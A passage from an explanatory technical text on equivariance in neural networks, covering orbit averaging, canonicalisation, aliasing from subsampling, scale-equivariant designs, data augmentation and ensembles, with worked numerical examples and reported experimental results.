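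A layer that starts with symmetric weights can lose its symmetry during training unless its structure enforces it. Wang compared two layers that act on a pair of 3D vectors, or six numbers. The unconstrained layer has 36 weights, and the other, which can only mix the two vectors, has four. Wang gave the unconstrained layer exactly symmetric weights and trained it on noisy data from a symmetric rule. Its weights moved away from symmetry by a distance of 0.015 with the training algorithm Adam and 0.005 with plain gradient descent. The four-weight layer's distance from symmetry stayed at zero with both. In a full equivariant model, the equivariance error after training was at most 0.0000032 under three different algorithms, which is the level of rounding error, compared with 0.665 for an ordinary network.

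### Orbit averaging

Someone who already has a trained network may not want to replace its layers. Orbit averaging leaves the network f as it is and runs it on every transformed version of the input:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ r(g)⁻¹ f(gx), summed over all g in the group,

where |G| is the number of transformations. The factor r(g)⁻¹ undoes the transformation on each output. For quarter turns this takes four runs, as in *Equi-Tuning* (Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2022), a method for adapting pretrained networks.

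Suppose the correct arrow for an image points to 315°. An ordinary network runs on four turned versions of the image, and after we undo each turn, its arrows point to 325°, 311°, 318° and 322°, which average to 319°. If we start from one of the turned images, the network runs on the same four pictures in a different order, so the averaged arrow turns exactly with the image. In symbols, f̄(hx) is the average of r(g)⁻¹f(ghx) over the turns g. Substituting k = gh makes each term r(h)r(k)⁻¹f(kx), and the average of these terms is r(h)f̄(x).

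Averaging also tends to reduce the error. The four errors in the example are 10°, −4°, 3° and 7°, and their squares average 43.5. The averaged arrow is off by 4°, so its squared error is 16. The difference, 27.5, is the variance of the four errors. Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026) show in *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* that averaging never raises the expected squared error on a symmetric task, provided that all orientations of an input are equally common.

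That condition matters for a network trained on upright images only. Suppose its errors are 0° on upright images, 20° after a quarter turn either way and 40° upside down. The averaged network is then off by 20° at every orientation. It is equivariant, but worse than before on upright images. Orbit averaging combines the network's outputs at all orientations, whereas a built-in symmetry carries the good upright result over to the others.

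Zhou and colleagues tried averaging on pretrained networks that predict how physical systems evolve. They scaled the error so that always predicting the mean would score about 1. For a fluid full of self-propelled rods, averaging over the eight rotations and reflections of a square reduced the error from 0.063 to 0.035 at the first predicted step and from 0.938 to 0.594 at the tenth. This required running the network eight times per step. Averaging didn't help on a set of shear flows, because the starting conditions weren't symmetric, even though the physical laws were.

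For a large or continuous group, the average must be estimated from a random sample, which makes the symmetry approximate. Zhou and colleagues sometimes used a single random shift per step, which required no extra runs. This usually improved longer predictions, but for a turbulent gas it raised the first-step error from 0.142 to 0.171. With eight random shifts, that error was 0.144. Groups such as changes of scale have no uniform distribution to sample from because they extend without limit.

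*Test-Time Symmetrization* proves that the number of random transformations needed grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. A network of 20 numbered nodes has about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible renumberings. By the paper's formula, running the model on about 1,300 random ones per answer is enough, with 95% probability, to at least halve the typical variation of its output across renumberings.

Poulenard and colleagues point out that the wrapped network processes each rotated version separately and combines them only at the end, whereas group convolution compares features at different rotations in every layer. Adding more runs doesn't fix this weakness.

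### Canonicalisation

Canonicalisation needs only one run of the main network. It brings the input to a standard pose, applies the network, and then undoes the change of pose on the output. For the small images of two by two pixels, the rule could be to turn the image until its brightest pixel is at the top left. The image 1 2 / 3 4 and its three turned versions then all become 4 3 / 2 1, so the network gives the same output for all four. Undoing each image's turn on that output makes the result equivariant.

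The transformation c(x) takes the standard pose to x. The whole procedure computes r(c(x)) f(c(x)⁻¹x), and it is equivariant if c(gx) = g c(x), meaning that the estimated pose turns with the input. An ordinary network trained to estimate the pose of upright images may violate this equation at other angles, and equivariance is then no longer guaranteed. *Eq.Bot* (2025), which wraps existing robot controllers in this way, allows either estimating the pose with an equivariant network or turning the image into all four orientations and letting an ordinary network select the best one. The four candidates are the same whichever of these orientations the input has, so the network selects the same image unless there is a tie.

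The standard pose also has to suit the main network. A rule based on the brightest pixel would turn many photographs of cups upside down, and a network trained on upright cups might misclassify all of those. The network would need a different rule or further training on images in the standard pose.

The standard pose can also jump, which is harder to fix. Suppose the top-left pixel has brightness 3.99 and the bottom-right pixel 4.00. If the bottom-right pixel fades to 3.98, the top-left one becomes the brightest and the standard picture makes a half turn, so a tiny change in the input gives the main network a very different picture. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe the same effect for a nearly spherical object whose only landmark is a small dent, and cite proofs that no rule avoids such jumps in general.

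Frame averaging is a compromise between using a single pose and averaging over all of them. It selects a few poses based on the input and averages the network's outputs over them. If two pixels tie in determining the pose, for instance, it uses both candidates. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) treats canonicalisation as the special case with a single pose. Averaging handles exact ties, but the output can still jump near a tie unless the weight of each pose changes gradually.

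Putting the whole input in one standard pose has another disadvantage for molecules. If the same group of atoms occurs twice in a molecule, in different orientations, the main network receives two different sets of coordinates for it. Local canonicalisation gives each atom its own coordinate system, based on its neighbours, so both copies get the same description. When the network passes information about directions between atoms, it has to convert that information from one atom's coordinate system to the other's.

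*Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2025) compares this approach with Equiformer, a widely used tensor-based network, on predicting properties of small molecules. The paper's four versions of it ran at 3.3 to 4.5 steps per second, against 0.8 for Equiformer, but Equiformer was more accurate on all four properties tested. Its error was only slightly lower for polarisability (0.050, against 0.052 for the best local version) but much lower for the strength of the dipole moment (0.010 against 0.018).

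## Where does the guarantee leak, and what happens with scale?

The proof that convolution is shift-equivariant assumed a signal arranged in a circle and a filter applied at every position. Photographs have edges, and most image networks skip positions to reduce computation. Either difference can break equivariance and the guarantee that depends on it.

### Keeping every second number

Image networks usually halve the width and height of their feature maps several times before the output, a step called subsampling. The simplest method keeps every second number. Two common alternatives divide the numbers into pairs and keep the larger of each pair (max pooling) or the mean. The table shows the results of all three methods for a list of eight features and for the same list shifted one and two places to the right.

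| Shift | Features | Every second number | Larger of each pair | Mean of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 9 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 9 0 0 | 0 9 0 0 | 0 5 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 9 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 9 1 0 | 0 4.5 0.5 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 9 1 0 0 | 0 0 9 0 | 0 0 9 0 | 0 0 5 0 |

When the input shifts by two places, each output moves by one place, so equivariance holds and r(g) is "move half as far". After a shift by one place, the first method loses the 9, and a strong feature becomes a weak one. Each further halving doubles the smallest shift that preserves equivariance, so after five halvings the guarantee covers only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels.

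Max pooling keeps the 9 but also picks up the 1, so its outputs sum to 10 instead of 9. A network that ends by averaging its last feature map therefore gets a slightly different result. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports this pattern in VGG-16, a convolutional network whose accuracy peaked when the shift matched the pooling step and dipped in between. Averaging over all positions at the end made the network much less sensitive to shifts, but the periodic dips remained.

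Fine stripes show the cause most clearly. If the features are 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0, keeping every second number gives 1 1 1 1, or 0 0 0 0 if the features are first shifted by one place. The stripes become a uniform area whose brightness depends on where they started, an effect called aliasing. The sampling theorem requires more than two samples for each repetition of a signal's finest pattern, and here only one is left.

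Azulay and Weiss (2018) found in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that a small shift or rescaling of an image could drastically change a convolutional network's prediction. Many people had assumed that convolution, or shifted copies in the training data, made these networks invariant to small shifts. Azulay and Weiss traced the architectural failure to subsampling that ignores the sampling theorem. They also found that training on shifted copies wasn't enough, because the networks learned to be invariant only for images very similar to typical training images.

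### Two repairs

One repair is to blur the features before subsampling, which removes patterns too fine for the wider spacing. The last column of the table is a simple case, because taking the mean of each pair is the same as blurring and then keeping every second number. The largest output changes only from 5 to 4.5 after a shift by one place, and the sum stays at 5. But blurring loses detail, since the stripes become 0.5 everywhere, like a plain grey area. Richard Zhang added such anti-aliasing to convolutional networks in 2019, and *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that it improved both accuracy and generalization in classification.

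Blurring before subsampling doesn't remove all aliasing, because operations such as ReLU can create new fine patterns. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) therefore changes both the subsampling and the nonlinear operations in a vision transformer, which applies the Transformer architecture to images. Vision transformers are even more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. The paper also uses a form of attention (the operation that combines information across the image) that is equivariant to shifts by whole pixels and fractions of a pixel. The resulting model was more robust to shifts chosen to cause mistakes than other models of similar size, and its accuracy was competitive.

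Xu and colleagues kept the detail and instead let the input determine which positions to keep. Their layer finds the largest feature, then keeps its position and every second position on either side. In the first row of the table, the 9 is in the third place, so the layer keeps the odd places and outputs 0 9 0 0. After a shift by one, the 9 is in the fourth place, so the layer keeps the even places and again outputs 0 9 0 0. It also records whether it kept the odd or the even places, which preserves the information about the shift. The method requires a single largest feature. If the two largest features are nearly equal, a tiny change can switch the choice from odd to even, much like the jumps in canonicalisation.

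To test this, they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it from the code. The 6,400 training images showed figures only in the top-left quarter and only at orientations from 0° to 90°. An ordinary convolutional autoencoder reconstructed figures poorly at other positions and orientations. An autoencoder with group convolution for quarter turns but ordinary subsampling also did poorly, so equivariant convolutions alone were not enough. With equivariant subsampling for shifts, the error was no worse at unseen positions than at those seen in training, but the network still failed at unseen orientations. The version with equivariant subsampling for both shifts and quarter turns handled unseen positions and orientations.

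### Edges and positions between pixels

Real images don't wrap around. If the list 5 2 0 1 shifts one place to the right, the 1 drops off the end and a new value fills the first place. Shifting the list back doesn't recover the 1, so the shift has no inverse.

Image edges also affect a filter's output. Networks commonly surround an image with zeros, known as padding, so that a filter has something to multiply at the border. With the filter (1, −1), a uniform image 1 1 1 1 then gives 0 0 0 1, because the last pixel has a zero as its neighbour. The 1 marks the border, and later layers can use such marks to compute an object's position in the image. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) found in *Using and Abusing Equivariance* that padding also strongly influenced how well their networks generalized to unseen rotations, but they could not explain why.

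Shifts by part of a pixel, and rotations other than quarter turns, need brightness values between pixels, which interpolation estimates from neighbouring ones. For example, shifting the row 0 8 0 0 right by half a pixel, by averaging neighbours, gives 0 4 4 0. A second half-pixel shift gives 0 2 4 2, whereas a shift by one whole pixel gives 0 0 8 0. Two half-pixel shifts don't add up to a whole one, so interpolated half-pixel shifts are not an exact action on pixel images. Interpolated rotations by 37° aren't exact either. Equivariance to such transformations can only be approximate, whatever layers the network uses.

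### What one pixel of image width can change

Quarter turns need no interpolation, and group convolution is exactly equivariant to them, but Edixhoven and colleagues showed that ordinary subsampling can still break this symmetry. Suppose max pooling uses two-by-two windows on an image five pixels wide. The windows cover columns 1 to 4 and leave out the right-hand column. An anticlockwise quarter turn moves that column to the top row, which the windows cover, and moves the left-hand column to the bottom row, which they leave out. The pooled features therefore come from different pixels. With an image six pixels wide, the windows cover everything and the problem disappears.

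In general, let i be the width of a square input, k the width of the window and s the step from one window to the next. Exact equivariance to quarter turns requires

(i − k) mod s = 0

in every layer, meaning that s divides i − k without remainder. The last window then ends exactly at the edge. For the image five pixels wide, (5 − 2) mod 2 is 1, and for the image six pixels wide, (6 − 2) mod 2 is 0.

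Edixhoven and colleagues first tested whether a network could exploit a violation. They trained a small network, supposedly invariant to quarter turns, to distinguish an image from the same image after a quarter turn. It did so perfectly when the image was 32 by 32 pixels, but could not when the image was 33 by 33 pixels and the rule held.

Training can also widen the gap unintentionally. The team trained a larger group-convolutional network to classify photographs from the standard ImageNet collection at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. The equivariance error in the last stage rose during training and ended higher than with random weights. Training preserves symmetry only in layers that are equivariant for all weight values, which excludes layers that violate the size rule.

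One experiment compared exactly and approximately equivariant versions of the same network on unseen angles, changing only the input size. Cohen and Welling's group-convolutional network for handwritten digits is exactly equivariant to quarter turns on images of 28 by 28 pixels, but only approximately so on 27 by 27 or 29 by 29. After training on upright digits, the exact version was significantly more accurate on rotated ones, although the approximate versions still beat an ordinary convolutional network.

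In another test, the training digits had angles centred on 45°, with a standard deviation of 20° or 40°. The exact network became almost invariant to all rotations, while the others became much less accurate at angles left out of training. Exact equivariance to quarter turns helps to explain this difference. With a standard deviation of 20°, about 98% of the training angles lie between 0° and 90°, and the equivariance extends what the network learns in that range to the other three quarters of the circle.

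The clearest figures come from the same comparison on larger datasets, where Edixhoven and colleagues tested each network on upright images and then on images rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The exact networks have only one column because their accuracy was the same in both tests.

| Images | Exact | Approximate, upright | Approximate, four turns | Ordinary, upright | Ordinary, four turns |
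|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.4 | 94.8 | 79.2 | 93.2 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 72.3 | 75.0 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 38.6 |
| ImageNet | 72.6 | 72.5 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 48.1 |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 86.7 | 86.3 | 83.3 | 82.2 | 68.8 |
| PatchCamelyon (tissue samples) | 87.4 | 87.5 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 82.4 |

The four-turn averages understate the failures because they include the upright images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the three turned versions alone works out to about 74% for the approximate network and about 39% for the ordinary one. The gaps are much smaller for flowers and tissue samples, which appear in many orientations in the training data.

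The approximate networks did slightly better on upright photographs from both CIFAR datasets. They could use the break in symmetry to distinguish upright images from rotated ones, which helps if every test image is upright. A designer who wants the guarantee can get it by changing the image size by a pixel or so, but has to check that the rule holds in every layer.

### Why scale is harder

Enlarging and shrinking form a group for an ideal image with unlimited detail and no edges. Each transformation multiplies all distances by a positive number. Scaling by 2 and then by 3 is the same as scaling by 6, and scaling by ½ undoes scaling by 2.

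On a pixel grid, shrinking an image to half its width merges every four pixels into one, and enlarging it again doesn't bring back the detail. Enlarging first loses the outer parts of the image, which no longer fit in the frame. So for real images, changes of scale behave like a group only over the limited range in which the object stays sharp enough to recognise and small enough to fit.

The scaling group also has no largest or smallest member. Another quarter turn always gives one of the same four orientations, but repeated shrinking eventually goes past the end of any finite list of sizes. In *Scale-Equivariant Deep Learning for 3D Data*, Wimmer, Golkov and colleagues (2023) used the factors 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 in a network that marks tumours in brain scans. Multiplying by 0.9 once more gives 0.656, which is not on the list. They note that this cutoff breaks equivariance beyond the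 boundary but preserves it for the listed factors within the range.

Their network marked tumours better than an ordinary one, but this is only weak evidence about how it handles unseen sizes. On full-size scans, its overlap score (1 is perfect) was 0.876, against 0.846 for the ordinary network. On scans shrunk to 0.7 scale, the scores were 0.868 and 0.840. The advantage was about the same at both sizes, and both networks had trained on randomly shrunk scans.

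### Scale channels

Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, tested a much wider range without showing the networks other sizes during training. A scale-channel network works in three steps:

1. It makes copies of the image at many sizes, for example from a quarter to four times the original.
2. It applies one network, with the same weights, to every copy. Each copy and its result make up a channel.
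3. For each class, it takes the maximum or the average of the scores from all channels.

Suppose the channels rescale the image by factors of ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, and their scores for the digit 7 are 0, 1, 8, 2 and 0. If the digit in the image doubles in size, the channel with factor ½ now produces the copy that the channel with factor 1 produced before. The scores shift one place to the left, becoming 1, 8, 2, 0 and one new score. The maximum is still 8 unless the new score is higher.

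The guarantee is therefore weakest at the ends of the list. After two more doublings, the 8 would drop off the list and the network could no longer rely on it. Jansson and Lindeberg recommend adding channels for sizes beyond those needed and training the whole arrangement from scratch. Training then favors low scores for digits that are far too large or too small, since high scores for them would cause mistakes.

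They tested several designs on MNIST handwritten digits, scaled to between ½ and 8 times their original size, in images of 112 by 112 pixels. Each network trained on 50,000 digits of one size (1, 2 or 4). The following accuracies are averages over these three training sizes, for test digits between sizes ½ and 4. An ordinary convolutional network got 54.8% right. It did well at its training size, but its accuracy dropped sharply when digits were larger or smaller than that by more than a factor of about 1.4.

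The first of two earlier designs replaced the maximum in step 3 with a trained layer that combined the scores from all channels. It scored 50.6%, no better than the ordinary network. The channels were equivariant, so their scores moved along the list as they should. But the combining layer had a separate weight for each channel, and when it was trained on one size, the weights for channels that matter only at other sizes could take almost any value without raising the training error. Adding channels made the results worse. When training covered all sizes from 1 to 4, the same type of network reached 99.3% in that range, so the design could handle many sizes but needed examples of them.

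The other design still took the maximum but slid the network across each whole copy. It scored 96.3%, which is much better, but its accuracy dropped at unseen sizes. An enlarged copy gives the sliding network many partial views, such as one corner of a digit, while a small copy shows the whole digit at once. A fragment of an enlarged 8 might resemble a 3 and get a high score. The set of views in the maximum therefore depends on the digit's size, so the argument for invariance fails.

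Jansson and Lindeberg's own design processes the same number of pixels at the centre of every copy. In an enlarged copy, these pixels cover a small part of the original image in fine detail, and in a shrunken copy they cover a large part coarsely. They call the design foveated, after the fovea, the small area of sharpest vision in the eye. For a digit of any size in the range, some channel contains the whole digit at a suitable size, and all channels process their area in the same way. The accuracy was 99.2% with either the maximum or the average. Between sizes 1 and 4, the choice of training size changed the accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

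This is close to the ideal result, but the digits were centred, on plain backgrounds, and large enough to stay legible. Accuracy fell to between 93% and 95% at sizes 4 to 8, where some digits no longer fit in the image. The network also generalized over a narrower range when its channels covered a narrower range of sizes. Reducing the step between channels from a factor of 2 to about 1.4 helped considerably, but reducing it further to about 1.2 made almost no difference.

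### Rescaling the filters instead of the image

One can double the size of the filters instead of shrinking the image by half. For ideal images the two are equivalent, but an ordinary three-by-three filter has no obvious version that is 1.4 times as large. Lindeberg (2020), in *Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, therefore built filters from a smooth formula that works at any size. Each filter blurs the image with a bell-shaped curve of width σ and then measures how steeply the brightness changes and how strongly it curves in different directions. Training determines how to weight these measurements.

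The measurements also have to be comparable across sizes. Suppose the brightness rises from 0 to 1 over 10 pixels, a slope of 0.1 per pixel. If the image doubles in size, the rise takes 20 pixels and the slope halves to 0.05. Lindeberg corrects for this by multiplying the slope by σ. With σ = 2 for the original and σ = 4 for the enlarged image, both products are 0.2. Curvature falls to a quarter when the image doubles, so its factor is σ². The network has several channels that use different values of σ but share the same trained weights, and it again takes the maximum over channels. In the ideal continuous case with unlimited channels, the result is exactly invariant for size changes that match the ratio between channels, such as powers of √2, and approximately invariant in between.

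An older alternative remaps the image into coordinates where enlarging becomes a shift, which ordinary convolution can handle. Lindeberg points out that this loses equivariance to shifts of the original image.

*Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (Perzanowski and Lindeberg, 2024) tests the method on harder images. The networks were trained on images of one size and tested on sizes from half to double that. On small greyscale pictures of clothes, accuracy was about 93% at the training size and almost the same at double size, but 4 to 7 points lower at half size. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it was 85% to 86% at the training size, 8 to 10 points lower at half size and 7 to 9 points lower at double size. A version with a single channel lost accuracy much faster as the test images became smaller or larger than the training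 size.

Perzanowski and Lindeberg attribute the losses at half size mainly to missing detail, which no built-in symmetry can restore. The loss at double size on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain. They suggest it may come from the textured backgrounds or from the mirrored borders they used to fill out the smaller images. Objects in the original photographs also vary in size, so the training data was not strictly limited to one object size.

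They then trained on traffic signs from one of three size bands, with only 400 training images for each size, and tested on signs from 17 to 64 pixels wide. Accuracy was nearly the same at all sizes, and it varied less than in three other designs with published results on the same images. It varied more on aerial photographs. Randomly switching off channels during training helped on both sets. Copying the weights of a trained single-channel network into every channel gave clearly worse results at new sizes than training all channels together. This fits Jansson and Lindeberg's explanation that the network has to learn to give low scores at the wrong sizes.

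### Objects that change size separately

All of these networks are designed for changes in the size of the whole image, as when a camera zooms in. If a dog walks towards the camera, the dog gets larger in the image but the wall behind it doesn't. Rahman, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer*, point out that such changes don't form a group. If the larger dog hides a ball, shrinking the dog in the image doesn't bring the ball back.

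They approximated these changes by stretching the image like a rubber sheet, and these stretches do form a group. A horizontal stretch might expand the left half of the image to fill 80% of the width and squeeze the right half into the remaining 20%. Everything stays in the same order and nothing disappears, so another stretch can undo it, and two stretches in a row equal a single stretch. The network then uses canonicalisation, in which an added component estimates a stretch, applies its reverse, and refines the estimate until it stops changing. It does this to the features between layers instead of to the image.

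In one test, networks read three-digit numbers in which each digit was resized separately, to between 0.4 and 2 times its original size. A Swin network, a type of vision transformer, scored 94.3% after training on randomly stretched images and 96.9% with the added component. Its invariance error, the squared change in output when the digits changed size, fell from 0.054 to 0.021.

The gain on photographs was small. Rahman and colleagues cut the main object out of each ImageNet photograph, filled in the background, and pasted the object back at 0.7 to 1.3 times its size. The added component raised Swin's average accuracy from 77.9% to 78.3% and reduced the invariance error from 0.0893 to 0.0882. Accuracy for objects at 0.7 of their size was 4.9 points lower than at full size without the component, and 4.6 points lower with it. Pasting a smaller object onto a fixed background is not a continuous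 stretch of the original picture, so even an exact symmetry under stretching would not guarantee the same answer for both pictures.

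## Can data augmentation give the same guarantee?

Augmentation puts the symmetry into the training data and leaves the network's layers unchanged. For a training example with input x and correct output y, it adds the transformed input gx with the matching output r(g)y. Quarter turns make one photograph of a cup into four, all labelled "cup", while a quarter turn of an arrow image labelled 315° adds a copy labelled 45°. This works with any network and any transformation that a program can apply, including resizing objects separately, which doesn't form a group. As with a built-in symmetry, someone has to choose the transformations and know what they do to the correct output, and a wrong choice trains the network on wrong answers.

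### An average over each orbit

For each training example, augmented training reduces the average error over the orbit:

(1/|G|) Σ L(f(gx), r(g)y), summed over all g in the group.

For a large or continuous group, the training program picks a random g from the group each time it uses an example, which gives the same average in the long run. The formula averages errors, whereas orbit averaging averages outputs, and an average of outputs can be right even when the separate outputs are wrong.

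The earlier arrow predictor shows why augmented training favours equivariance. Orbit averaging reduced its squared error from 43.5 to 16, so 63% of the error came from disagreement between orientations. Training lowers the total error, which can reach zero only if this disagreement disappears. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) uses such a split to measure how much of a network's loss is due to its equivariance error.

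But every term in the formula belongs to the orbit of some training example. Quarter turns sort the 24 small images from earlier into six orbits of four. If training covers three of these orbits, augmentation can make an ordinary yes-or-no classifier right on all 12 images in them. On the other 12 images, the classifier could still answer in 2¹² = 4,096 different ways. An invariant classifier could answer in only 2³ = 8 ways, because it gives one answer for each remaining orbit. So the augmented classifier, unlike the invariant one, may recognise a new object upright but not upside down.

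### Supplying all the angles, or only some

Wang tested how the result depends on the range of augmentation angles. A fixed, exactly equivariant network generated the correct outputs, so rotated examples had exactly the right labels. Wang then trained an equivariant network with about 3,500 parameters and an ordinary one with about 20,000 on scenes with orientations between 0° and 90°. Wang also trained more copies of the ordinary network on the same scenes, rotating the scenes by new random angles in each pass through the data. The range of angles differed between copies. In 3D, the rotations could be about any axis.

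The table shows the error outside the original range of orientations divided by the error inside it, over five runs.

| Training | Ratio in 2D | Ratio in 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant network, no augmentation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary network, no augmentation | 67.3 | 950.9 |
| Augmented, angles up to 90° | 118.9 | 37.6 |
| Augmented, up to 135° | not tested | 2.10 |
| Augmented, up to 180° | 22.7 | 1.46 |
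| Augmented, up to 270° | 2.9 | not tested |
| Augmented, up to 360° | 1.06 | not needed |

(In 3D, 180° already covers everything, since a turn of 270° about one axis is a turn of 90° about the opposite one.)

In 2D, augmentation up to 90° didn't help at all. The ordinary network failed because it lacked other angles, and this augmentation only added examples at angles already in the training data. Augmentation over all angles lowered the ratio to 1.06 in 2D and 1.46 in 3D, but it left no angle unseen, so these ratios measure how evenly the network learned the orientations it trained on. The equivariant network reached 1.00 after training on only a quarter of the circle.

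The augmented networks also remained only approximately equivariant. Wang measured the largest gap between f(gx) and r(g)f(x) as a share of the output's length. Full augmentation reduced this gap from 1.40 to 0.078 in 2D and from 1.22 to 0.051 in 3D. The equivariant network's gap was at most 0.0000003, which is rounding error.

However, when Wang supplied all rotations in 3D and increased the amount of training data, the ordinary network's average error over all rotations eventually fell below the equivariant network's. Someone who can supply every orientation and cares about average accuracy may therefore do better with augmentation.

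When augmentation covered only some rotations, using a larger network and more data did not close the gap in error between the supplied angles and the others. Wang limited augmentation to half of the circle in 2D and to rotations of at most 90° in 3D, then increased the number of scenes from 256 to 4,096 and the layer width from 64 to 1,024. The largest networks had about 300 times as many parameters as the equivariant one. Between the smallest network with the fewest scenes and the largest with the most, the ratio of error at the other angles to error at the supplied angles rose from 29.8 to 48.9 in 2D, because error fell faster at the supplied angles. In 3D the ratio stayed between 41 and 106. Every network trained for the same 2,000 steps, and even the largest is tiny by current standards, so large models might behave differently.

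Augmentation over all rotations left a small gap in planning too. Wang used three versions of a 3D world model to choose actions in 288 tasks, then divided the final orientation error on rotated tasks by the error on the originals. The ratio was 1.401 for the ordinary model, 1.071 for the augmented one (95% confidence interval 1.008 to 1.119) and 1.000 for the equivariant one. Yet the augmented model's internal predictions were no closer to equivariance than the ordinary model's. Augmentation normally rotates the label with the input, which trains the network to rotate its output. Here the target was a latent from the model's own encoder, so nothing in the training required latents to rotate with the scene.

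### Averaging at test time as well

Orbit averaging at test time can work poorly with a network trained only on upright images, because the average includes its poor outputs at other angles. Training with augmentation removes this weakness because the network is trained at every angle used in the average. For a finite group, combining the two methods gives the full guarantee, including that the error on a new object is the same at every rotation in the group.

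*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested a related combination while measuring how many training examples a symmetry saves. In theory, an invariant model needs about |G| times fewer examples, since each example stands for its whole orbit. The inputs are points in a ring around the origin. The ring is divided into 2n equal sectors that alternate between two classes, so rotating a point by 360°/n leaves its class unchanged. A random 5% of the labels are wrong. All the models use the same small network of 1,185 parameters. The equivariant model runs it on all n rotated copies of a point and averages the outputs, while the ordinary model runs it once.

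Adly started with training sets of 50 examples, doubled the size repeatedly, and recorded the smallest size at which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. He then repeated the experiment with new random seeds and a slightly different training procedure. For n = 1 and n = 2, the equivariant and ordinary models needed the same number of examples. The table shows the other cases, and its last column is for a model that averaged its outputs only during training.

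| n | Equivariant, main run | Ordinary, main run | Equivariant, repeat | Ordinary, repeat | Averaged in training only, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 200 | never |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 100 | 800 | never |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 | never |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | 1,600 | 3,200 | never |

The task gets harder as n grows, so both models need more examples. Adly therefore took the ratio of the examples each model needed (ordinary/equivariant) and defined the exchange rate as the slope of log₂ of this ratio against log₂ n. A rate of 1 means that doubling the size of the group doubles the saving, as the theory predicts. The main run gave 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.92 to 2.05, but this interval ignores variation between random seeds. The repeat gave 0.47, with an interval of −0.63 to 1.72 when seed variation was included.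 A third run with more finely spaced training sizes gave −0.82, with an interval of −4.82 to 1.71. At n = 12, the saving was 16-fold in the main run and twofold in the repeat. The symmetry probably saves data on this task, but the experiment doesn't establish how much.

The model in the last column, which Adly calls "augmented", was trained by averaging the outputs for all n copies and computing one error for the average. This differs from the usual form of augmentation, so the model's failure is weaker evidence against augmentation than it seems. Suppose a positive score means "yes", the right answer is "yes", and the network gives two copies of a point the scores 5 and −1. The average is 2, which is a correct "yes", so training does little to correct the −1. At test time the network runs only once, and on the second copy its score of −1 means "no". Ordinary augmentation would have computed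 a separate error for the −1 and pushed it up.

When Adly let this model average at test time too, it needed exactly as many examples as the equivariant model for every n. The two models' accuracies were identical to the last bit at every stage of training in all 245 pairs of runs. This was guaranteed because the two models perform the same computation in training and testing. The result confirms that the missing average caused the failure, but it doesn't show how many examples ordinary augmentation would have needed. Adly also notes that this equivalence doesn't extend to group convolution, which compares orientations inside the network.

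For continuous rotations, averaging is only approximate, even when used in both training and testing. Wang averaged an ordinary network over 4, 12 and 60 rotations in 3D, and the ratio between unseen and trained orientations fell from 466 to 96 and then to 1.16. The equivariance error stopped falling at 0.012, because an average over 60 rotations is exactly equivariant only to those 60. Averaging also made the network about 85 times slower. Canonicalisation based on the main axes of the point cloud reached rounding error in a single run, except near shapes whose main axes are ambiguous.

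### Averaging many networks

Averaging the outputs of an ensemble can also extend equivariance beyond the training data, without transforming the input at test time. An ensemble is a set of networks that start from different random weights and train separately on augmented data. Gerken and Kessel proved that the average output of infinitely many such networks is exactly equivariant if the networks are also infinitely wide. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes the condition on width. The result holds throughout training and for every input, even one unlike the training data.

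A network with two weights shows how this can be. Suppose the correct output doesn't change when the two pixels of an image swap places, and the network multiplies the pixels by its weights, adds the products and applies ReLU. With weights (3, 1), it outputs 6 for the image (2, 0) and 2 for the swapped image (0, 2), so it is not invariant. A second network with weights (1, 3) outputs 2 and 6. The average of the two networks is 4 for both images. The same happens for any image, because swapping the pixels has the same effect as swapping the weights. In general,

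f(gx; θ) = r(g) f(x; g⁻¹θ),

where θ stands for all the weights and g⁻¹θ for their transformed version.

Training on augmented data keeps mirrored pairs of networks mirrored. The data contain every example in both versions, so the two networks have the same total error and training corrects them in mirrored ways. If the first moves to (2.5, 1.2), the second moves to (1.2, 2.5). The usual random start is as likely to produce (3, 1) as (1, 3), so a network and its mirror image are still equally likely after training. The average output over all possible trained networks is therefore invariant. For tasks where the output should transform with the input, the same argument shows that the average is equivariant.

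The theorem has several assumptions:

- Augmentation draws transformations uniformly from the whole group. This excludes unlimited shifts and changes of scale.
- The random starting weights are as likely as their transformed versions. Independent draws from a normal distribution satisfy this.
- The architecture allows the transformed version of any weights that it allows. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels is still 3 by 3 after a quarter turn, but an L-shaped filter would point another way, and the theorem doesn't cover a network limited to filters of one such shape.
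- The operations between the layers commute with the group, and the loss doesn't change when the output and the correct answer transform together.

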